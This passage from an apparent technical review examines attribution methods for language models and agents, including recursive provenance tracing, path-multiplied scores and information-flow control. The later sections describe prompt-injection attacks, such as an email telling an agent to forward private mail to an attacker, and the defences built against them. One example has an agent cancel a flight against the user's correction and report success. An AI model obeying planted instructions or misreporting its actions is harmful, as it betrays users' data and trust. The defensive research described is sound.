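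Higher is better for both. Trinh and colleagues combine them into a *base-model score*, $\sqrt{\text{sufficiency} \times \text{necessity}}$. *Ranking stability* is the rank-biased overlap between a method's rankings of the six passages before and after fine-tuning, with half the weight on the top passage. The *combined score* is the harmonic mean of the base-model score and ranking stability, which is closer to the lower of the two. *Source separation* is the share of passages that a method assigns to the correct collection.

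For example, TracLLM's top passage on Qwen3-8B had a sufficiency of 0.86, so it recovered 86% of the accuracy gained from all six passages. Its necessity was 0.44, so removing it lost 44% of that gain. The base-model score is $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.44} = 0.62$. TracLLM's ranking stability on this model was 0.34, which gives a combined score of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.62 \times 0.34}{0.62 + 0.34} = 0.44.$$

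### How fine-tuning changed the rankings

Ranking stability ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the four methods and three models. Two random orderings of six passages would overlap by 0.31 to 0.33 on average, depending on how places beyond the sixth are counted, so the lowest results are barely better than chance.

The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which use the probability of the response, also shifted towards lower values after fine-tuning. TokenShapley compares hidden states instead. The distribution of its scores changed little, but its ranking stability was only 0.42 to 0.46.

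Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. Accurate removal scores should produce this result, because once a model can answer without the context, all six scores approach zero and tiny differences determine their order. But fine-tuning also changes a model in other ways, and ContextCite's random removals can give a different ranking each time. Separating these effects from the effect of the new knowledge would require a control, such as a model fine-tuned on unrelated text.

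### Why the combined score favours different methods

TracLLM had the best average combined score, whereas ContextCite had the highest LDS in every comparison. One reason for the difference is that part of TracLLM's calculation is close to what the sufficiency test measures. TracLLM gives a passage the larger of two numbers: twice its removal effect, or the rise in the response's log-probability when that passage alone is added to an empty context. The second number gives TracLLM an advantage on the sufficiency test, just as AttriBoT has one on Drop@1.

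Accounting for stability also changes how the methods rank. With the top three passages on Qwen3-8B, TracLLM had a higher base-model score than TokenShapley (0.65 compared with 0.53), but TokenShapley had a higher combined score (0.47 compared with 0.45) because its ranking of passages was more stable.

The tests also used different data. The combined scores come from multiple-choice security questions, while the LDS and Drop@k results come from other question-answering datasets and news summaries. The task could therefore explain the change in order as much as the measure does.

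The results for LLaMA-3-8B may also depend on very few questions. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, every sufficiency and necessity value on this model is a multiple of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This would happen if the six passages raised the base model's total of correct answers by only eight. A single question would then change a score by 0.125. Such a small total gain would also explain why removing TracLLM's top passage lost 75% of the gain but removing its top two lost only 38%.

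### Telling learned passages from new ones

No method distinguished passages in the fine-tuning data from held-out passages much better than chance. The best source separation was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA-3-8B, where guessing would give 0.50. However, the test included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the base model got wrong. Because the fine-tuned model can answer these questions without either kind of passage, an accurate removal score should be near zero for both and so differ little between them.

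The methods also don't produce source labels, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules to derive them from the scores. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as new if it has at least one sixth of the total positive score, and as learned otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule divides each score by the highest one and compares the result with a threshold that depends on how well the model can produce the response without context.

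Both rules use the relative sizes of the scores. Under the one-sixth rule, scores of 0.02, 0.01 and four zeros give the same labels as scores of 20, 10 and four zeros, yet only the small scores suggest that the model had already learned the answer. The rules also label an irrelevant passage as learned, because it scores low too. Changing the threshold didn't help on the two 8-billion-parameter models, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't fully explain the failure.

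The labels are also doubtful. Trinh and colleagues describe the questions and answers in this test as drawn from the training data. If the models were trained on the questions, they may have memorised the answers that way and not learned them from the passages labelled as learned. That would help explain how Qwen3-8B reached 96.8%.

Many held-out passages may not support the answer. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on making models forget, reports that a search of the held-out collection for longer words from the correct answers found a match for only 46.1% of the 1,987 questions. In four of five matches checked by hand, the shared word was a coincidence. *SHRED* therefore estimates that the collection could teach the answers to 10–15% of the questions, though five cases are a weak basis for an estimate. Trinh and colleagues searched by meaning and probably found better passages, but their procedure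 keeps the top three even if GPT-4o rates them low.

The held-out passages may also not be new to the models, since "never seen" refers only to the fine-tuning. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), both collections consist of text found by keyword search on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the models' original training data may have included either collection.

GPT-4o was told to preserve every fact and add only short transitions when rewriting the text, but a transition may make little sense once the passage before it is removed. The rewritten text also differs from the text used for fine-tuning, so the experiment tests overlapping knowledge rather than repeated wording.

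Trinh and colleagues used fine-tuning as a stand-in for the way models normally acquire knowledge, because they can't know everything a public model saw in its original training. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and made three passes through the data. They recommend repeating the experiment with other fine-tuning methods and settings. Facts learned from varied sources over a long training run may affect attribution differently.

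### Should the passage keep its score?

Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage's score should stay the same when the model has already learned the same information, because a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes. But suppose two models give the same answer from the pandas page, and only one already knew the function. Deleting the page might lower the answer's log-probability by 0.01 in the model that knew it and by 5 in the other. A score that stayed the same would not reflect this difference. It would measure how well the page supports the answer, which is corroborative attribution.

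Using a removal score to decide what a reader needs risks discarding useful evidence. Checking whether each passage supports the answer is better suited to that decision. A removal score near zero is still correct for someone who wants to know whether the page changed the answer.

That score still doesn't show how the model produced the answer. The model could get the fact from either the page or its weights, just as it could get a policy from either of two documents that state it. It may therefore have read the function's name from the page even though it would have given the same answer without the page. Unlike a second document, the copy in the weights isn't something a user can delete.

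### Classifiers of knowledge source

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs of where an answer came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model had recalled a name or read it in the context. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B using Wikipedia passages.

The researchers first tested whether each model could supply a name from a passage without seeing the passage in full. If it could, they removed every mention of the name, so the model had to recall it to complete a sentence. If it couldn't, they left the name in the passage for the model to read. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model, each with only one apparent source for the answer. The main classifier applies a linear formula to a weighted average of the model's hidden states across its layers.

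The best classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.96 on new Wikipedia passages. Classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording alone explains only part of the result. The main classifier was also right 92% to over 99% of the time on two other question sets. In one set, every question came with a passage containing the answer, and in the other none did, so the two sets are easy to tell apart.

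Brink and colleagues therefore ran harder tests:

- When they paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, the classifier still attributed 92% of the answers to the model's memory. It wasn't just detecting the presence of a passage.
- When the context contradicted what the model knew, F1 was 0.77 to 0.81. An earlier classifier, trained on such conflicts, scored 0.64 to 0.76.
- When an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 72.4%. A more complex classifier fell to 54.1%, close to guessing.

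In the case of the pandas page, where either source is enough to answer the question, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models tend to use the context when both sources are available. If so, a passage with a removal score near zero would often be one the model did use. But no independent label shows which source the model used in these cases. The test with misleading matches shows that the classifier is partly influenced by whether the answer's words appear in the context, which they always do when the passage contains the answer.

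These classifiers also can't replace attribution scores, because they detect whether an answer came from context or memory but not which passage it came from. Each model needs its own classifier, and Brink and colleagues say theirs works poorly when an answer has no clear name or similar phrase to examine.

### What to do with a low score

A user who finds a low score should run the question again without any context. For a response $R$, context $C$ and query $Q$, the effect of the whole context is

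$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid Q).$$

If the pandas answer has a log-probability of −0.05 with no context, this effect is only 0.03. The model would almost certainly have given the same answer without the context, so the low score doesn't show that the page is irrelevant. When the effect is large, as in the refund example with its two policy documents, the user should try removing related items together.

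The query has to make sense on its own for this test, so "Will I get it back?" needs to become "Will my travel insurance refund a flight I cancelled because of illness?" Scoring the whole response, or generating a new one, is also better than scoring a late phrase that earlier words may make predictable.

A model that fails to answer once may still know the answer. Brink and colleagues tried three prompts for each name: a direct question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the original passage cut off just before the name. They counted the name as known if any of the three prompts produced it. A user can likewise rephrase the question and collect several answers.

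Those answers can agree and still be wrong. *KScope* (2025) reports that, without context, models more often had one consistent answer, right or wrong, than several conflicting ones. Supporting context made consistent correct answers more common on every dataset and model tested, though it sometimes led models to guess. A document that seems redundant may therefore still be needed to check the answer.

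Abbas and colleagues edited the fact in the document and asked again, which shows whether the model would follow a change. This matters for the pandas page because pandas 2 removed `df.append()`, and a model might keep recommending it from memory.

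## Tracing influence through intermediate turns

In the airline conversation, the agent can base its refund promise in turn 28 on its own conclusion in turn 24, without going back to the customer's illness in turn 23 or the insurance field in turn 9. A method that scores all the earlier turns in one pass therefore tends to give the original sources low scores. Tang and colleagues call it *provenance collapse* when the pass stops at a nearby turn and misses where the information entered the conversation. Here it stopped at turn 27, which only confirms the cancellation.

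### Direct and total effects

Suppose someone deletes the user ID from turn 3, leaves the rest of the transcript in place and recalculates the probability of the promise. The probability would hardly change, because the later turns still contain everything the agent looked up with that ID. But if the ID had been missing from the start, the agent couldn't have found the booking and would have had no basis for the promise. The ID therefore has almost no *direct effect* (the change when the later turns stay fixed) but a large *total effect* (the change when the agent redoes everything that follows).

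A low single-pass score for turn 3 can therefore be an accurate estimate of that turn's direct effect, and is misleading only if read as an estimate of its total effect.

The same choice arises with search agents, which run several searches before answering. *LOTAPO* (2026) scores a search by replacing it and its results with a placeholder, keeping all later searches, and measuring how likely the correct answer remains. An early search that helped only by suggesting a better second search would score close to zero. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) instead deletes one of the ten documents a search returned and reruns the agent from that step. According to the paper's title, static retrieval utility does not predict this causal utility.

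Provenance collapse also occurs within a single reply, when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. According to *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), existing tools tend to credit this intermediate reasoning over the original input. The paper presents FlashTrace, an attribution method for such models, and reports that even one recursive step back through the reasoning makes the scores more faithful.

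### The recursive trace

Tokengeist, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, repeats the single pass on each model-written turn it finds. It works as follows:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the target span, and give each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. Keep the three highest-scoring turns and draw an edge to each.
3. If a kept turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
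4. If it is a tool result, follow the recorded link to the assistant turn that called the tool. This link needs no scoring and has a fixed weight of 1.
5. If it is an assistant turn, including one reached in step 4, return to step 1. The whole turn is now the target, and only the turns before it can be sources.
6. Stop any path after eight edges. If a path reaches a turn that is already in the graph, add an edge to it instead of a second copy.
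7. When the trace is complete, look at the edges leading back from each turn and delete those that score less than 0.85 times the strongest.

Suppose the first pass scores turn 27 at 0.100, turn 24 at 0.090 and turn 26 at 0.040. The cut-off is 0.085, so the trace keeps the edges to turns 27 and 24. Scoring turn 24 might then give 0.080 for turn 23 and 0.075 for turn 9, both above the new cut-off of 0.068. Turn 23 is a user message, so that path ends. Turn 9 is a tool result, so the trace moves to the call that produced it and continues through the earlier lookups to turn 3.

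Recursion adds the missing path but doesn't remove the irrelevant turn 27, because the first step is the same single pass as before and the strongest edge always survives the cut-off. The added path also depends on turn 24, which only narrowly passed the cut-off. If turn 24 had scored 0.080 in the first pass, step 7 would have deleted its edge and everything reachable only through it.

Each recursive step requires another attribution call, but many paths end quickly. With averaged attention, a single pass took about 0.2 seconds per target on ConFETTI, one of the two sets of test conversations, and the full trace took about 0.6 seconds. On the longer TauBench conversations, the full trace took about 1.2 seconds.

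### Results on MTCABench

To test the method, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a benchmark of 3,970 target spans in 685 conversations with tool-using agents. Of these conversations, 109 come from ConFETTI and 576 from TauBench, in which GPT-4.1 acted as an airline or retail agent. Each target has a *gold* provenance graph, the reference for scoring a trace. The longest path in a gold graph averages 3.6 edges for ConFETTI and 6.9 for TauBench.

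*Edge F1* combines the share of predicted edges that are in the gold graph with the share of gold edges that the method predicted. *Source recall* is the share of original sources in the gold graph that the method reached. The table gives results for 493 ConFETTI targets and about 3,100 TauBench targets. Tang and colleagues had not used any of these targets to choose settings. Each cell gives the single-pass score, then the recursive-trace score, in percent. The attributing model is Llama-3.1-8B for every method except text similarity, which doesn't use the model's internals. The text similarity results are averages over runs with four models.

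| Base scorer | ConFETTI edge F1 | ConFETTI source recall | TauBench edge F1 | TauBench source recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 39.5, 72.1 | 34.6, 92.6 | 20.3, 52.5 | 18.6, 89.1 |
| AT2 | 39.6, 71.2 | 38.1, 92.7 | 17.0, 40.3 | 21.0, 88.0 |
| AttnTrace | 27.2, 46.6 | 51.9, 91.8 | 14.7, 20.2 | 35.5, 76.8 |
| ContextCite | 38.3, 65.1 | 38.5, 83.2 | 16.1, 38.1 | 27.7, 78.9 |
| Text similarity | 26.7, 37.4 | 58.5, 80.7 | 10.3, 14.7 | 39.8, 76.5 |

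Recursion improved both measures for every scorer, and the other three attributing models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) showed the same pattern. The single pass did well when the target came directly from an original source, but such targets make up only 15% of the ConFETTI set and 8% of the TauBench set. When the information had passed through intermediate turns, the single pass had an edge F1 below 35%, compared with about 70% for the recursive trace.

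Part of this advantage comes from the task itself. A single pass draws edges only from the target, so it misses all edges between earlier turns. It also keeps at most three turns, while the recursive traces on TauBench contained about 18 turns on average, in conversations that averaged 27. A larger graph makes high source recall easier to reach, and a method that returned every user and system turn would reach 100%. The rise in source recall from 18.6% to 89.1% is therefore best read alongside edge F1, which reached only 52.5%.

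Attribution could also miss sources in a long conversation if attention to distant text is weak. To separate this effect from that of intermediate turns, Tang and colleagues grouped sources by their distance from the target and by the number of edges between them. Among ConFETTI sources at least ten turns away, the single pass with averaged attention recovered 31.8% of those one edge from the target, 16.4% of those two or three edges away and 6.2% of those four or more edges away. The recursive trace recovered more than 90% in each group. So intermediate turns make sources harder for the single pass to recover, even at a similar distance. Distance also matters, because the single pass's recovery of sources one edge away fell from 65.0% within four turns to 31.8% at ten or more.

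### Separating recursion from the base scorer

Tokengeist adds to a single pass the recorded links from tool results to their calls and the repeated scoring of assistant turns. Tang and colleagues tested a version with the links but no repeated scoring. The table shows the results for averaged attention as means over the four models.

| Measure | Single pass | With recorded links | Full recursive trace |
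|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI edge F1 | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| ConFETTI source recall | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| TauBench edge F1 | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |
| TauBench source recall | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |

The links from tool results to their calls account for more than half of the gain in edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. These edges are easy to get right because annotators were told to connect each tool result only to its call, and the tracer follows the same rule. Some of the remaining gain also comes from this rule, since the recursive trace reaches more tool results and then follows their links. But on TauBench the links add less than one point of source recall, so the trace reaches the original sources mainly through repeated scoring.

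In a second control, using the text-similarity scorer, recursion raised source recall on TauBench from 39.8% to 76.5% but edge F1 only from 10.3% to 14.7%. Repeating even a weak search will often reach a user turn, but finding the right intermediate turns requires a better scorer.

The gain doesn't depend on attention, since it also appears with ContextCite, which fits its scores to the effects of randomly removing parts of the context. On TauBench, ContextCite had a lower edge F1 than averaged attention for two models and a higher one for the other two. It is much slower because every call needs 64 runs on altered contexts. A recursive trace on TauBench with Qwen2.5-7B takes about 70 seconds.

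### Tracing text the model wrote itself

In the main TauBench test, Llama and the other models processed conversations that GPT-4.1 had written. Their attention therefore showed how they processed the finished text, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 produced it. To address this, Tang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the assistant turns and kept the recorded user messages and tool results unchanged.

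A recorded tool result fits the new conversation only if the model makes an equivalent call. The models got up to eight attempts at each call and reproduced 44% to 51% of the calls. The test then included only targets for which the same model had written every assistant turn on the gold path.

On ConFETTI, Llama with averaged attention had an edge F1 of 52.5% for the single pass and 83.0% for the recursive trace when tested on its own text. On TauBench, the scores were 32.1% and 58.7%. These scores are higher than in the main test, but the surviving targets had shorter paths. For Llama on TauBench, the longest path averaged 3.4 edges for the surviving targets, compared with 4.8 for all targets in the rewritten conversations.

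Tang and colleagues also compared the attention from rereading a finished turn with the attention from generating it token by token. For 36 turns that Llama had written, the two gave the same ranking of source turns. When they left out the system prompt that Llama had seen while writing, the top three sources matched in only one of the 36. Tracing how a model wrote a stored conversation therefore requires the complete original input, including instructions that the user never saw.

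Llama's source recall on TauBench was almost the same whether it traced GPT-4.1's text (89.1%) or its own (89.3%). So a method can score high on the benchmark without access to the model that wrote the conversation, and a high score can't show that a trace describes that model's computation.

### What the gold graphs measure

Language models also produced the gold graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the target spans, and four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol) independently traced each span back to its sources. The instructions defined a dependency as content that was causally necessary for the later turn, but the four models judged necessity by reading the transcript.

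Three of the paper's authors reviewed GPT-5.4's graphs for 100 targets and accepted 95, including some with minor problems. An automatic check found formal defects, such as quotations missing from the cited turn, in 18.9% of all of GPT-5.4's graphs. A majority vote among the models selected most graphs in the final benchmark, which contains none of these defects. One author settled 52 difficult or borderline cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph. The three models that shared the final instructions agreed closely on which turns belonged in a graph (F1 between 0.91 and 0.93), though models from one company may share mistakes.

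The benchmark scores therefore measure agreement with this annotation. No one removed the user ID from turn 3 and reran the airline agent to see whether the promise disappeared. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold graphs are not the model's internal causal graph.

The annotation distinguishes the source of an error from the evidence against it. In one ConFETTI conversation, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The gold trace of that report leads to the first request, which the agent followed. The correction, which it should have followed, is the evidence against the error. With averaged attention, recursion raised the F1 for finding the sources of such errors from 0.155 to 0.657. The F1 for finding the corrective evidence stayed low, at 0.296 for the single pass and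 0.281 for the recursive trace. Contributive attribution should give this result, although the benchmark has only 108 targets of this kind.

### Multiplying scores along paths

Tokengeist returns a graph with a separate score on each edge. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that combines edge scores into one score for each part of the prompt. CAGE can use any base scorer that rates how much each earlier token or sentence influenced each generated one.

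CAGE first sets negative scores to zero. It then divides the scores for each generated item by their total, so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ij}$ is item $j$'s share of the direct influence on item $i$. To find the influence along a path, CAGE multiplies the shares on its edges, and then it adds up all the paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate item, and so on. The sum has a finite number of terms because influence runs only from earlier items to later ones.

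Suppose an agent writes an eligibility summary and then a refund promise, with these shares:

| Generated item | Illness | Insurance field | Greeting | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Promise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The illness receives 0.1 directly and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through the summary, or 0.5 in total. The insurance field receives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42, and the greeting receives 0.08. The three scores sum to 1. A method that counts only direct influence on the promise would give the illness and the insurance field 0.1 each.

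Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base scorers on Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). One task used school-level maths problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted as distractors, and on these CAGE raised *attribution coverage* by an average of 40%. Attribution coverage is the share of the original problem sentences whose score is within 50% of an equal share. Scores do better on this measure when they match what a reader would expect, and it assumes that every original sentence matters equally, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

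The tests of faithfulness showed smaller gains. In two versions of the test, Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than the direct scores in every comparison, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% for the larger models on two other tasks, repeating facts and answering multi-step questions. Because these tests rescore the original output, they don't measure total effects.

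The rule that shares add up to 1 stops the products from growing without limit. In a test on Qwen 3 8B using scores obtained by removing sentences, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.186 with this rule, 0.212 without it and 0.214 when negative scores were also allowed. With a scorer that combines attention and integrated gradients, the three versions differed by less than 0.01.

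The rule also discards the size of the scores, because dividing by the total keeps only their ratios. A summary that the model could have written from knowledge stored in its weights therefore passes on as much influence as one that depended entirely on the documents. Setting negative scores to zero hides opposing evidence, as it does in Grad-ELLM.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the sign and the size of each token's effect. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the chosen tokens masked, then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens, so that their scores add up exactly to the change. The target can be the whole response, including the written reasoning, in which case the scores count a prompt sentence's effect on intermediate steps as well as on the answer. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did better than six other methods,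 including FlashTrace, on 10 of 13 tasks in one deletion test.

This avoids multiplying scores along paths, but it doesn't show which steps led to the answer, so a sentence that affected only an abandoned line of reasoning would still get credit. Because the response stays fixed, the score adds up direct effects on each part of it and doesn't measure what would happen if the model reasoned again.

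### When the product is wrong

Suppose an agent reads two records and writes a summary: "The customer has full travel insurance. She checked two bags." The first sentence comes from the insurance record and the second from the baggage record. The records then drop out of the context, and the agent promises a refund based on the first sentence of the summary.

Removing the baggage record lowers the log-probability of the summary by 6, and removing the insurance record lowers it by 4. Their shares of the summary are therefore 0.6 and 0.4. The summary is the only source for the promise, so its share of the promise is 1. Multiplying the shares along each path gives the baggage record a 0.6 share of the promise and the insurance record 0.4.

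If we remove the baggage record and let the agent write a new summary, the sentence about the bags disappears, but the sentence about insurance remains and the promise is unchanged. The baggage record has no effect on the promise, yet it ranks first. The edge scores in this example are exact, so a better base scorer wouldn't correct the ranking.

The error comes from treating the summary as a single item. The table shows how much the log-probability of each of its two sentences falls when the source is removed.

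| Sentence in the summary | Effect of baggage record | Effect of insurance record | Sentence's effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Bags | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A source influences the promise through the summary only if a sentence in the summary depends on the source and the promise depends on that same sentence. Multiplying the scores within each row and then adding the products gives 0 × 5 + 6 × 0 = 0 for the baggage record and 4 × 5 + 0 × 0 = 20 for the insurance record. Adding up each column first and then multiplying the totals gives 6 × 5 = 30 and 4 × 5 = 20, which wrongly ranks the baggage record above the insurance record.

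Scoring sentences separately, as Walker and Ewetz did in their experiments, fixes the problem in this example. But the problem can recur within a sentence such as "The customer, who checked two bags, has full travel insurance." Scoring smaller units reduces it, though even a single word such as "eligible" can depend on several facts, only one of which matters later.

Tokengeist can produce a similar error, even though it doesn't multiply its scores. After the first step, it explains each assistant turn as a whole, including parts that didn't matter for the target. If turn 24 had also mentioned the customer's bags, the trace could include the baggage record as a source of the refund promise. Tang and colleagues chose whole turns because smaller units would make the graph larger and its scores harder to compare. They leave tracing by sentence to future work.

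Multiplying shares along a path can also greatly understate an item's influence. If the path from the user ID to the refund promise has five edges with a share of 0.5 each, their product is about 0.03, even though the agent couldn't have looked up the booking without the ID. This happens because an item's share falls whenever other items also contributed, even if the result depended on every one of them.

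### Testing a path

Individual edges are easier to test than whole paths. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that removes each part of a prompt and each step of a model's written reasoning, one at a time, and rescores all the later steps. Each run therefore tests every edge that starts at the removed item. A text with 30 parts has 435 pairs of parts but needs only about 30 runs. Wei and colleagues call these effects local because they apply to one fixed text. Finding out what the model would have written without the removed item requires letting it continue from the altered text.

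For a path, this means changing the source and rerunning the agent from that point. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this many times for each change. It also resamples the agent's decisions with nothing changed, to measure how much the outcome varies by chance. Suppose the agent promises a refund in 18 of 20 unchanged reruns, 17 of 20 without the baggage record and none of 20 without the insurance record. The baggage record then has no clear effect, whatever score its path received.

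Reruns become difficult when the agent makes a tool call whose result isn't in the record. *EDGE* (2026), which traces how one error in an agent's work leads to another, rewrites the text containing the first error and reruns the agent with every tool output unchanged. A judge then checks whether the second error is still there. This isolates the effect that passes through the agent's reasoning, but it blocks any effect that passes through the tools. In the airline case, the user ID influences the promise through a series of lookups. If those lookups still returned the original booking after someone changed the ID, the test would show little or no effect, even though the path to the promise begins with that ID.

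## Using attribution scores as weights on derivation edges

When someone finds an error in an agent's records, they need to know which later conclusions relied on it. Attribution scores could narrow the search by serving as weights on the derivation edges of a provenance graph. A system could also use these weights to decide which memories to withdraw, what a person should review first, what to drop from a long context, or which publishers to credit. Mistakes have different consequences in each case, so a weight that is accurate enough to set the order of review may be too unreliable to justify withdrawing a memory.

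### When labels spread to everything

The clearest case for selective edges comes from security. *Information-flow control* labels data and passes the labels on to anything a program makes from that data. One label might show whether the data came from a trusted source, and another might list who may read it. An output that combines several inputs inherits all their restrictions. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

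*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, but one email contains an instruction to forward a private message to an attacker. In the basic design, each response takes on the labels of every message and tool description in the model's input, so everything the agent writes after reading the emails counts as untrusted. A rule that only trusted tool calls may send messages then blocks the attack, but it also blocks the summary the user wanted. Costa and colleagues call this way of passing on labels sound but possibly too conservative. It is sound because any response that untrusted text could have influenced is labelled untrusted.

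Instead of scoring influence, FIDES keeps untrusted tool results out of the model's context by storing them in variables. The model sees only a variable's name and can pass the contents to another tool without reading them. If it needs a fact from the hidden text, a separate model with no access to tools can read the text and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. With GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic design under the same enforcement.

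Hiding the text doesn't suit every task, because an agent sometimes has to read a document to decide what to do next. Costa and colleagues note that their framework could also support methods that identify which messages influenced a response and regenerate the response from those messages alone. The new response would carry only those messages' labels.

### Screening dependencies with a small model's attention

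Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *RTBAS*. Before each step, a screener selects the parts of the history that the next message or tool call depends on. The step takes the combined label of those parts, and the system hides any part of the history whose label is stricter than the combined one. If that label breaks the policy for a tool call, the system asks the user to confirm the call.

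One version of the screener asks another language model which parts matter. The other combines attention with gradients. For input token $i$ and output token $o$, its score is

$$\sum_{l,h}\left|\lambda_{l,h}(i,o)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_o}{\partial \lambda_{l,h}(i,o)}\right|,$$

where $\lambda_{l,h}(i,o)$ is the attention weight in head $h$ of layer $l$ and $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the loss on the output token. This approximates how much the loss would change if the model couldn't see the input token. Because GPT-4o's attention weights aren't public, a small open model reads the same text and supplies the scores.

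In a preliminary test, Zhong and colleagues labelled 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls as related or unrelated, by matching patterns or judging the meaning. They scored each input by dividing its highest token score by the highest token score in the whole context. With OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model, 74% to 86% of the scores for unrelated inputs were below 0.2. But a cut-off at 0.2 would also have missed 14% of the labelled dependencies when GPT-4o had run the agent, and 44% when Claude had.

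The working screener replaces this cut-off with a small neural network, which predicts whether the output depends on each part of the history from summary statistics of the attention to that part. Zhong and colleagues built the network's dataset from 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and the network reached 81% accuracy on test examples. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors were missed dependencies. The labels record what a tool call appears to depend on, not the measured effect of removing an input.

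In the full AgentDojo test of RTBAS, GPT-4o ran the agent and Phi-3-Mini supplied the attention scores. RTBAS blocked every attack that would have broken its security policy. Under attack, the agent lost 3% of its task success with the attention screener and less than 1% with the language-model screener, though the paper's abstract gives a single figure of 2%. Without attacks, it lost 7.4% and 10%, respectively. On the banking tasks, the attention screener roughly doubled the running time, from 4.4 to 8.7 seconds, because the agent has to write a trial message before the screener can score that message's dependencies.

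The protection against attacks comes from hiding text, so the attack results don't show that the screener identifies dependencies accurately. If the screener wrongly leaves out an untrusted web page, the system hides the page, so the agent may fail at the task but can't follow the page's instructions. If it wrongly includes the page, the user may get an unnecessary request for confirmation. Zhong and colleagues therefore say that screening errors reduce usefulness but not security, provided that the labels and policies are right. A system that used the same scores to label outputs without hiding any text would not have this protection.

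A separate test of 37 cases involving private data is more informative about accuracy. Always asking for confirmation led to 11 unnecessary requests. The attention screener reduced this to 6 and the language-model screener to 3, but each failed to ask in 4 cases where it should have. The paper's definitions of its two error rates appear to be swapped, so these counts follow its discussion of the results. Zhong and colleagues also measured how often each method identified exactly the right kinds of private data behind a tool call. The language-model screener did so 70% of the time and the attention screener 57.3%. With no screener, every call is assumed to use all the private data in the context, which was correct 56.7% of the time, so the attention screener was barely more accurate on this measure.

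### Edges that need no estimate

Some edges can come straight from the software that runs the agent. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, use such edges to repair an agent's work after someone has identified a faulty memory. For each step, the software stores the identifiers of the memories, claims and tool results involved, and the repair program turns them into typed edges such as "cite", "support", "produce" and "derive". The repair then works as follows:

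1. Follow the edges forward from the faulty memory to every claim, plan, action and later memory that may depend on it. A step doesn't count as affected merely because it came later.
2. Keep any affected step that also has support from a trusted source outside the affected part of the graph.
3. Delete the faulty memory, and set aside memories made from it if they have no other support and still contain the faulty fact.
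4. Rerun the remaining affected steps that lead to the final answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. The method produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of cases and needed 5.7 model calls per case. When a language model judged what to repair, the figures were 77.3% and 9.8 calls. However, when they asked the last question again using the repaired memory store, the failure returned in 26.6% of the cases the method had repaired, compared with 12.1% for the language-model judge. Rerunning almost every step lowered this rate to 7.1% but took 24 calls.

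These results come from one run, and the faulty memories were identified in advance for every method. The approach also requires complete records, because a missing edge leaves a contaminated conclusion in place. False edges cause unnecessary withdrawals. If the stored identifiers come from the model's own citations, any errors in those citations also become errors in the edges.

Step 2 applies to the refund example, in which documents A and B both state the policy. If A is wrong, the promise can stand because B also supports it. But if B was copied from A and no one recorded this, B will look independent and the false promise will remain. The check is also lenient because it accepts one trusted source even if that source supports only part of a step. For example, a plan that sets both a destination and a budget can pass with a source that mentions only the destination. Removing the check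 raised recovery slightly, to 88.0%, but the repair then preserved 98.6% of the sound memories instead of all of them.

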